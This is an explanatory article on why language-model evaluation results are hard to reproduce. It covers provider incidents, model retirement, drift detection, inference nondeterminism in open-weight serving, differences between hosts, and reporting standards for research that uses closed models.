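- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
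- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic had tested the length limits internally for several weeks and found no harm. When it later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the deletion bug hard to reproduce.

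Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected, so a benchmark that called Opus 4.6 directly should have been safe during these weeks. One that ran through Claude Code could have lost points without any change in the model ID. Anyone testing a product needs to save the product's version number as well.

On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an API incident notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed both of its main text interfaces and the batch service as affected. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers. An evaluator with GPT-6.1 Sol results from that day would do well to repeat some of them.

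### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so 61 days later, on 30 November. Its minimum notice period for public models is 60 days. Requests to the model on Anthropic's API now return a "not found" error.

Counting from the dates in their IDs, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, Opus 4.1 lasted 12 and Haiku 3 lasted 25. For its newest models, Anthropic gives a date before which it does not expect to retire them, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should remain available until at least 9 November 2027, though the listed dates are tentative.

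A year is short compared with the time it takes to publish research. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles. The median age of the model at online publication was 474 days. Sonnet 4.5 was in service for 427 days, so a study of it with that delay would have appeared almost seven weeks after the model was retired, too late for readers to check the results.

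*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) applies a similar measure to 5,242 medical papers. It counts a paper as rapidly outdated if the provider retires the model within two years of publication. Every paper about Sonnet 4.5 counts, including one published on the day the model was released.

Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5. It may suit a business, but researchers cannot use its scores to confirm or refute those from Sonnet 4.5, and a script that sets the temperature to zero will not run on it unchanged.

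After a model is retired, a replication can still test whether a study's conclusion holds for other models. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) re-examines a study that used three GPT snapshots, all due for shutdown in 2026, to detect security flaws in blockchain programs. Its first step needs those snapshots because it repeats the original test with the same prompt, data and measures. The second can be done without them, since it tests whether the main pattern, catching many real flaws but also raising many false alarms, appears in models from other families.

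### Preserved weights and lost access

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

The commitment keeps a future rerun possible but gives researchers no access now. Anthropic was exploring ways to keep selected models public after retirement, and now says on its deprecation page that it hopes to make past models available again "at some point". It also acknowledges there that retirement takes models away from researchers who need them for comparative studies. If Sonnet 4.5 returns, it may run on different chips and software, so evaluators should expect similar scores but not identical text.

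Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so an evaluator who misses Anthropic's deadline should check whether either still offers the model. Each uses a different serving stack from Anthropic's, and the 2025 routing fault showed that quality can differ between stacks.

### Fifty findings retested on newer models

Evaluators who can't return to an old model may want to know whether its results still apply to new ones. Zou, who worked on the GPT-4 comparison, addressed this question with Queen in November 2026. Their paper, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

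They ran each finding's set-up on the newer models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared its size on 30 September 2026 with the size in the original paper:

$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An $e$ of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if $e$ is 0.2 or less. By this measure, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger.

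Some findings about older models no longer hold. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations when given the same prompts. Models have also mostly stopped miscounting letters and overlooking facts in the middle of long texts. Findings about preferences and judgement have lasted better. For example, models that grade other models' work now favour their own answers more strongly than the original study found.

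The verdicts describe a trend across models, so a finding can count as expired even if the effect remains strong in a particular model. The cutoff of one fifth is also a choice, and a stricter cutoff would move some findings from "expired" to "weakened".

This study shows differences between models rather than changes to the model behind one name. Newer models' accurate citations do not mean that the 2023 measurement was wrong, or that the old ChatGPT model changed after the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, also distinguishes historical measurements from claims about current models. It argues that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative about the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if it leaves out how the test was run. Results from a 2023 model become misleading when an author uses them to claim, in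 the present tense, that "language models invent citations".

Publication delays make that mistake more likely. Queen and Zou published their study directly on a website. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) says that months of peer review would probably have made its results outdated.

### Rerunning control questions

The simplest way to detect drift is to rerun a fixed set of control questions on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this monthly with ChatGPT. The model's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Scores tended to move in steps, with notable changes from March to April and from June to July, which suggests new versions rather than a gradual decline. The score on an emotion recognition test rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July but was back at 25.10% in September, so comparing only June with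 September would have missed the change.

To set up such a check, the evaluator:

1. chooses questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so that small changes show;
2. asks each question several times at the start and saves the full responses;
3. repeats the procedure at fixed intervals with the same prompts, settings and parser;
4. compares the scores question by question and looks for a difference larger than chance would produce.

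In the earlier example of 200 questions with ten answers to each, two sessions on an unchanged model typically differ by 1.2 points. A gap of more than 2.4 points is significant at the 5% level, but weekly checks at that level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Raising the limit to three standard errors, or 3.7 points, reduces false alarms to about one in seven years, but the checks then miss smaller changes.

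The saved responses help to explain an alarm. They would have shown at once that GPT-4's answers had shrunk to a single word. Running the check at the same hour each week also helps, because the daily cycles Tschisgale and Wulff found in GPT-4o's grades could otherwise be mistaken for drift.

This method misses faults that start and end between sessions. The token fault on Opus 4 ran from a Monday to a Thursday, so a check every Friday would have missed it. The method also misses changes in abilities that the questions don't cover, and gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

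### Comparing the outputs themselves

A score records only whether each response was right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare the text of the responses to test whether two sets could have come from the same probability distribution. To look for drift, the evaluator collects the first set from the API on one date and the second on a later date, using the same prompts and settings.

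The test begins by measuring how similar two responses to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues line the responses up and count the positions where both have the same token. They then average this count over three kinds of pair: old with old, new with new, and old with new. The distance between the two sets is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

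where $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matching positions. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose that two old responses agree at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at only 15. The distance is then 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. If the model hadn't changed, an old and a new response would be about as similar as two old ones, and the distance would be close to zero.

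To check whether a distance of 12 is more than chance would produce, the evaluator can mix the two sets, split them at random into a false "old" and "new" set, and calculate the distance again. After repeating this many times, the evaluator flags a change if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on open-weight models they had deliberately altered, using changes such as watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts, about ten responses to each and up to 50 tokens per response, the method detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

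The test needs sampled responses, because with greedy decoding a shift among the less likely tokens would not show.

Gao and colleagues' test is weak at detecting small numerical changes. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers than any of the other alterations. Its power to detect quantization and watermarks also fell when they compared characters instead of tokens, which an evaluator may have to do if the provider doesn't publish how its model divides text into tokens.

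Rare faults are even harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a set of 250 responses will include only about two from that server. These experiments used short answers, so they don't show how well the test works on a model that writes thousands of hidden tokens before answering.

A positive result means that the distribution has changed, but the model isn't necessarily worse. Even a new style of greeting could cause a positive result, so evaluators also need control questions to see whether the change affects the score.

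*DiFR* describes another test, in which the evaluator checks how highly a trusted local copy of the model ranks the tokens the API returned. This works for open-weight models, but outside evaluators can't use it on closed models because only the provider has a copy.

### Tracking token probabilities

Where an API returns log probabilities, they can reveal a model change sooner than text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a one-letter request, "x". The evaluator sends it many times, averages the log probabilities of the first output token and compares the average with later ones. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. If a log probability typically fluctuates by 0.05, the average of 100 independent requests has a standard error of 0.005, so a lasting shift of 0.05 stands out. Detecting the same shift by comparing text would take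 far more output, because most small changes in probability don't change which token is chosen.

However, one short prompt tests little of the system. It may not reach the servers that handle long requests, where a fault like Anthropic's routing error could arise, and the first token of the response cannot reveal a bug that deletes reasoning halfway through an agent's work. A harmless hardware change can also trigger an alarm. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` once provided an easier clue to such changes, but evaluators of GPT-6 Astra have neither the fingerprint nor the log probabilities.

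## Open-weight models as the deterministic comparison

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can keep the same weights indefinitely, because nobody else can update or retire them, and can choose the hardware and software that run them. But even with greedy decoding, scores vary between local runs unless the evaluator controls much more than the temperature, and a score that never varies can still be wrong. A single run therefore doesn't establish an exact score, and some of the uncertainty in a comparison with a closed model can come from the open-weight model rather than the closed model's API.

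### Twelve ways to run one model

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. They used 12 configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. A laboratory might reasonably use any of these configurations.

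The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500. The first two models are reasoning models.

| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, bfloat16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
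| AIME, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 1.30 | 0 |
| AIME, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |

The largest figure, which the abstract describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst configurations. Two configurations picked at random would therefore typically differ by about 13 points, or four of the 30 problems. The length of the model's answer to the same AIME problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

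Much of the instability on AIME comes from the test's small size. On the larger MATH500, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers in bfloat16 diverged at some point between configurations, yet its score had a standard deviation of only about one point.

### More precise numbers

The formats in the table differ in how finely they round. Bfloat16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. Each extra bit halves the rounding step, so FP32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than bfloat16. The order of addition can still vary with FP32, but the resulting differences are so small that they rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens. With FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged.

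FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 on six configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points for the average of 16 runs on AIME and 0.4 for the average of 64. Random sampling alone would produce about as much variation, although they attribute most of it to limited precision. If the within-question variance averages 0.1, the mean of 16 runs on 30 problems has a standard deviation across reruns of $\sqrt{0.1/480}$, or 1.4 points, and for 64 runs the figure is 0.7. The FP32 standard deviations, 1.2 and 0.7, are close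 to these. Precision therefore seems to matter a great deal for a single greedy run and much less for an average of many sampled runs.

### Prefix caching

Running one model on one GPU, one request at a time, may still not make outputs deterministic if the server uses prefix caching. When a prompt begins with text the server has already processed, prefix caching lets it reuse the stored keys and values. Agents benefit most because they resend the whole conversation at every step.

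*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-turn tasks in which a model uses software tools. The experiment used greedy decoding and sent requests one at a time, so other requests could not affect the arithmetic. It covered ten configurations on two serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM. With caching off, every repeat was identical, including the log probabilities of all 277,280 tokens.

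With Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, turning caching on changed 36.2% of the episodes at 16-bit precision and 75.0% at 4-bit. Repeating the experiment with ten random task orders gave averages of 37.4% and 82.5%. On vLLM, which the study ran only at 16-bit precision, caching changed 62.5% of the episodes for the same model.

The likely cause is the batch effect from the Feynman experiment, this time within a single request. The model computed the cached values for its earlier messages one token at a time as it wrote them. Without the cache, the server processes the same tokens together in large groups, which can change the order in which it adds numbers.

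Many people run local models with quantized weights to save memory, so the rise at 4-bit precision matters in practice. Near ties between tokens were hardly more common with quantized weights, but caching typically shifted the gap between the top two logits by 0.16 at 4-bit precision, compared with 0.028 at 16-bit. When the 4-bit weights were converted back to a 16-bit file and run on the ordinary 16-bit kernels, caching changed only 33.4% of the episodes. The extra divergence therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, and other serving programs may behave differently.

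The changes had no detectable effect on average accuracy. On school mathematics problems, 20 of 1,300 results differed between the cached and uncached versions, 13 in favour of caching and 7 against. The net gain was 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.15 to 1.15.

A second cache in llama.cpp, on by default since October 2025, is easier to overlook. It keeps whole conversations between runs. In the experiment, repeating the same cached run on the same server changed 31 of 80 episodes with this second cache on, and only one with it off. If an evaluator runs a benchmark twice without restarting the server, the first run may therefore affect the second.

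Turning off the second cache made requests about 5% slower, and restarting the server took 2.2 seconds. Turning off prefix caching altogether made requests take almost three times as long. An evaluator who only needs to repeat the same sequence of requests can keep prefix caching on and start each run on a fresh server. An evaluator who needs each answer to depend only on its own request has to turn prefix caching off or use kernels that give the same result with or without it.

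### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode with batch-invariant kernels, so evaluators no longer have to send requests one at a time. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation listed NVIDIA H- or B-series GPUs as a requirement, but the mode now also supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and some AMD and Intel hardware.

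vLLM's list of models tested in batch-invariant mode includes DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, but not newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Other models may work, but evaluators should check by running the same prompts alone and in a batch and comparing the log probabilities. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of the mode on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. Qin and colleagues later found mismatches on Gemma 3 4B, which is still not on vLLM's list.

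Some common speed features are also a problem. In August 2026, the vLLM developers' task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, still listed prefix caching as "nice to have". It also listed speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens for the full model to check.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that deterministic mode supports prefix caching with some attention kernels, including FlashAttention 3 and Triton, but not with FlashInfer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the mode defaults to either FlashInfer or Triton, so evaluators who want caching there should select Triton explicitly.

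SGLang's deterministic mode is slower than its default mode, but the slowdown is smaller than with the original batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines experiment.

Deterministic serving works with sampling as well as greedy decoding. In both programs, a request can set a temperature above zero and a seed, and repeating the request with the same seed gives the same text. An evaluator can therefore run a benchmark with five seeds at the developer's recommended temperature and publish the seeds. A second laboratory with the same hardware and software should reproduce all five runs exactly, which no closed API guarantees.

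### Agreement between types of GPU

Even with batch-invariant kernels, a lab with different hardware may get different text. Switching manufacturers doesn't avoid the problem, because Fu and colleagues found disturbances of similar size on three types of NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on the A100, L40S and H100. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of a benchmark's problems had different answers on at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the share was at most 0.51%, but it was above zero in five of the twelve model-benchmark combinations.

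The paper's own method, ReproFuse, is designed for exact agreement. It uses ordinary 32-bit units, which follow a published arithmetic standard, rather than the GPU's tensor cores, whose internal rounding differs between generations. It also adds numbers in an order that depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. All the answers agreed in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the answer to one problem differed because of the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

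The paper also explains why small numerical differences still matter in long answers. Let $\Delta$ be the typical change in the gap between the top two logits when the model moves to another GPU, and $\rho$ the density of near ties. The share of positions with a gap smaller than $\Delta$ is about $\rho\Delta$. Half the changes widen the gap instead of closing it, so the chance $p$ of a reversal at one token, and the chance that two answers of $L$ tokens differ, are roughly

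$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\Delta \qquad\qquad P(\text{different}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

The measured density was between 0.06 and 0.17. At a density of 0.1, a typical bfloat16 change of 0.063 gives a 96% chance that two 1,000-token answers differ. LayerCast's typical change between the H100 and the other GPUs was 0.000036, which lowers the chance to 0.2%. For a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens, the chance rises to about 3.5%. Greater precision makes divergence proportionally rarer but doesn't eliminate it unless the GPUs' numerical results match exactly.

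Some apparent hardware differences come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2, which turns a conversation into a prompt, normally inserts the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, GPUs appeared to differ on up to 37.6% of the problems solely because the date had changed. Using the same date in every prompt removed the discrepancy.

### Why a score that always repeats still has an error

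If an evaluator made each of the 12 configurations in the study by Yuan and colleagues repeatable, their AIME scores would still differ from one another. A score from four L40S GPUs with batches of 8 is no more correct than one from two A100s with batches of 16. A deterministic score is therefore one of many equally valid scores, and rerunning the same configuration cannot show how much the others differ from it.

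Evaluators also have to choose a prompt and a temperature. Epoch AI compared how four evaluation libraries run GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Each library used different instructions, and their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though the differences were not statistically significant on so few questions. An evaluator who picked one of these set-ups and ran it deterministically would report a single score from that range, and readers would not learn that other set-ups could give different scores.

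Uncertainty from the choice of questions also remains. For a greedy score of 60% on 200 questions, it is about 3.5 points.

### A closed model at 62% and a local model at 60%

Suppose a closed model averages 62% over five runs of a 200-question test. A local open-weight model scores 60% on the same questions in one deterministic run. For each question, the evaluator takes the closed model's share of correct answers (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1) and subtracts the local model's result (0 or 1). The 200 differences average 0.02, which is the two-point lead. If their standard deviation is 0.45, the standard error of the lead is

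$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2 points, so the test does not show which model is better.

An evaluator who treats the local score as exact could reach the opposite conclusion. If the closed model's within-question variance averages 0.15, its five-run average has a rerun spread of $\sqrt{0.15/1000}$, or 1.2 points. With 20 runs, this falls to 0.6 points, and a two-point lead looks like more than three standard errors. But the extra runs reduce only the rerun spread of the closed model's score, so the correct standard error of the lead would fall just from 3.2 points to 3.0.

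Restricting the claim to these 200 questions removes the uncertainty about which questions the test contains, but the ranking remains unsettled because the local score still depends on the configuration. In bfloat16, the two reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested varied by 1.04 and 1.59 points on 500 problems, which corresponds to 1.6 and 2.5 points on 200. Combining this variation with the closed model's 1.2 points gives the lead a standard error of 2.0 to 2.8 points, at least as large as the lead.

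Running the local model with several seeds would reduce the standard error. The variance of the differences is $0.45^2$, or about 0.20. Suppose that half of this, 0.10, comes from having only one local run. Five runs with different seeds, at a similar average score, would reduce that part to 0.02. The standard deviation of the differences would then be about 0.35 and the standard error 2.5 points. The evaluator also needs more questions, about 2,400 at that standard deviation for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point lead.

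### The same weights on different hosts

When several companies serve the same open-weight model, the weights are supposed to be identical, so differences between its scores must come from serving, settings or chance. Comparing these scores shows how much a serving stack can affect them, which outsiders can't test on a closed model.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond and averaged four runs on each. The news site The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6, tested on 15 hosts, scored about 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

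Rounding cannot explain a gap of 40 points. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so rate limits lowered some hosts' scores. Cut-off answers and output limits lower than advertised also lowered scores. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort that Epoch AI set for gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels, which would have been hard to spot from a single score. Hosts also served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

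Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, began checking hosts after users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. But Moonshot also found widespread differences between its API and other hosts that these settings did not explain.

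Its published checks first confirm that a host enforces the right settings, then run several benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches basic image-handling errors. The AIME 2025 problems, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, catch caching and quantization errors that short tests miss. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

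Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* also records whether a host's model calls tools as often as the original. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking called a tool in 1,958 responses on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its Turbo service and 1,703 on Fireworks, 13% fewer than on the standard service. Every call on all three was correctly formatted, so checking only the formatting would have missed the drop on Fireworks.

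Running the model locally does not prevent such errors. An engineer trying to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results for Kimi K2 on vLLM at first got much worse results, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells users to download versions of the model with corrected chat templates. A deterministic run with the old template would have reproduced the fault every time.

More recent measurements come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and the services that host them. In August, it began comparing hosts with its own reference copy of each model, which runs the official weights with the developer's recommended settings. On a tool-calling test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. On a set of hard academic questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the strictest output limits scored no more than half as high as the reference. Most hosts of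 DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

The reference scores are averages of repeated sampled runs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* specifies three repeats for the tool-calling test, 10 for the academic questions and 25 for a test of long documents. The confidence interval for each host combines the host's uncertainty with the reference's. The published settings for the reference copies include no deterministic mode, and the Kimi K3 copy has prefix caching on. Averaging repeated runs is sounder than comparing every host with one frozen run, because chance error in that run would shift every comparison in the same direction. The intervals reflect only variation between repeats, so they show whether a host matches the reference on these questions but not how it would do on others.

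Closed models probably have fewer such faults, because the developer usually runs the service and can test it against its own copy of the model. Faults still happen, as they did with Claude in 2025. An evaluator comparing a closed model with an open-weight one should run the open model through its official API, or use a host or local copy that reproduces its published scores. Otherwise, the closed model may score higher only because the open one was badly served.

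### Greedy decoding, recommended settings or equal budgets

Greedy decoding for both models works best on short-answer tasks, such as classifying documents or extracting dates. It shows which model's first choice is right more often, without sampling luck. Few current closed models allow it, though, and GPT-6.1 Terra does so only with reasoning off. If only the open-weight model uses it, the comparison mixes differences in decoding with differences between the models. This can be unfair to the open model, since DeepSWE lost 11 to 15 points on software tasks at temperature zero.

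Running each model at its developer's recommended settings shows which does better when used as intended. This suits a leaderboard or a choice between products, and it is the only one of these designs that treats GPT-6 Astra and an open-weight model alike. Artificial Analysis uses the developer's recommended temperature where there is one and 0.6 for other reasoning models. The API format can also affect scores. MiniMax, a developer cited by Epoch AI, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own format and OpenAI's older standard format.

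Under recommended settings, one model may use far more computing than the other, so a model that scores three points higher after writing ten times as many tokens may not be the better choice. Comparing the models on an equal budget shows a buyer with a fixed sum to spend which one gets more right for the same money, time or computing.

Giving two models the same output token limit is a poor way to match their budgets, because a low limit cuts off answers. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond. Choosing effort levels at which the two models cost about the same per question is better.

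The evaluator can also give the cheaper model more attempts and take the majority answer. If there are two possible answers and the attempts are independent, taking the majority of three raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 65%, but lowers it from 40% to about 35%. Extra attempts therefore help most when the model tends towards the right answer, or when a program can check which attempt succeeded.

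For most comparisons between closed and open-weight models, recommended settings with repeated runs seem best, as long as the evaluator also reports each model's cost. Equal budgets are better when the result will decide a purchase. Greedy decoding is mainly useful for debugging.

A deterministic local model is useful as a control. The evaluator can run it with the same script each time they test the closed model, keeping its hardware and software unchanged. If the local model's output changes, something in the evaluator's set-up has changed, such as a date in the prompt. If its output stays the same but its score changes, the cause is in the grading. If neither changes and the closed model's score falls by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably on the provider's side.

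## A reporting standard for research that uses closed models

Many researchers use closed models as tools rather than testing them. They have a model sort documents into categories, extract facts or assign scores, and then analyse the results statistically. Coqueret and colleagues wrote their July 2026 paper for these researchers. Coqueret's co-author Lars Vilhuber is data editor for the journals of the American Economic Association, and checks whether a paper's data and code produce its published numbers.

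In the paper's example, a model labels the tone of corporate filings, the reports that companies submit to regulators. The labels go into regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another, and the paper examines how variation in the labels affects the results. It concludes that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, and proposes a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, with guidance for authors and data editors.

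### From a wrong label to a wrong regression

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companies with negative filings have lower share returns the following month. In truth, 20% of filings are negative, and the returns after them are 2 percentage points lower. The model mislabels a random 10% of filings, whatever their tone. Out of 1,000 filings, it labels 260 as negative, but only 180 of those (69%) really are. Of the other 740, 20 (2.7%) are negative. The regression therefore compares two mixed groups:

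$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} \times \big[P(\text{negative}\mid\text{labelled negative}) - P(\text{negative}\mid\text{labelled other})\big]$$

The bracket comes to about 0.67, so the researcher finds an effect of 1.3 points instead of 2.

Labelling each item three times and taking the majority helps if the errors are independent. The majority label is then wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the measured effect rises from 1.3 to 1.8 points. But if the model always mislabels a standard legal warning as bad news, it will make the same error all three times and the measured effect will stay at 1.3 points.

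Errors that are related to the outcome can reverse an effect as well as shrink it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use three datasets to show that the choice of measurement can flip the sign of a regression coefficient. They warn that a perfectly stable set of labels can give the same wrong coefficient every time.

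Earlier studies disagree about how much run-to-run variation matters. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility* (Yu, 2023) used a model's reading of financial news to choose US shares. The sentiment labels varied substantially between runs, and the resulting portfolios and returns varied even more. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found that statistical inferences in finance and accounting stayed robust, and that combining three to five runs made the outputs more consistent.

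Both findings can be right. A regression averages over thousands of labels, so many random errors cancel out. But a portfolio contains only the shares with the best scores, so a few changed labels near the cutoff can change which shares it holds.

Researchers need some expert labels to correct stable errors. Suppose a model labels 26% of 10,000 filings as negative. Experts label a random 500 of them and find that the model's share is 6 points too high in that sample, so the corrected estimate is 20%. Its standard error is about 1.4 points. The uncorrected figure has a smaller standard error, 0.4 points, but it is biased. Using only the experts' 500 labels would have given a standard error of 1.8 points.

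Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend design-based supervised learning, which applies this idea to regressions. They find that it restores valid results but reduces precision, and that combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision.

### What the article and the replication package should contain

A replication package is the data and code that authors deposit with a paper. Readers need enough information in the article to judge the result and enough in the package to recompute it.

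For generative models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask authors to report the exact model version, prompt, temperature and other sampling settings, software and, for an API, the date of access. They also ask authors to release the data and, where possible, the code. They recommend running the task several times, reporting the variation, and basing the number of runs on how uncertain the results are.

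Even a careful record may not identify the exact model version. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six hosted models 200 times each for six random numbers from 1 to 49, and recorded the model ID from each request and response. For Mistral's model, both IDs were the alias `mistral-large-latest`, so nobody can tell from the IDs which snapshot answered.

Authors should also list the settings they did not send. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares disaster reports by language models with human-written ones, lists some settings as "default / unsent". This label shows that the provider chose the value, whereas an empty cell could equally mean that the authors forgot to record it.

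Sending a setting doesn't guarantee its intended effect. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of GPT-5.1 and two other hosted models and set the temperature to 0 "for deterministic decoding", but a temperature of 0 does not guarantee deterministic decoding on a hosted model. Anyone repeating the test also needs the effort level to know whether GPT-5.1 was using its reasoning mode at all.

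The record has to cover how researchers processed the answers they received. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist on how the authors handled malformed answers, exclusions and multiple generations. The paper's script looked for a choice in a special tag, then for the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B", then for a single letter at the end. It recorded which rule it used for each answer, so readers can check whether the results depend on the less reliable rules.

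Evaluations with several stages need more detailed reporting. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a standard for systems that retrieve documents, use tools or pass one prompt's output to the next. It covers the prompts, the configuration of any judge model and a snapshot of the retrieved material. Without that snapshot, a second laboratory could run the same model on different documents and wrongly attribute the difference in scores to the model.

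When Vilhuber gave the talk *Reproducibility in an AI World*, few data editors had much experience with replication packages that used language models. Almost none of the more than 1,700 packages did. A data editor can't expect new API calls to return the same labels, but can run the analysis on the saved labels and check every number that follows from them. The package should therefore keep the labeling separate from the analysis, so that running the analysis does not trigger thousands of paid requests and overwrite the original answers.

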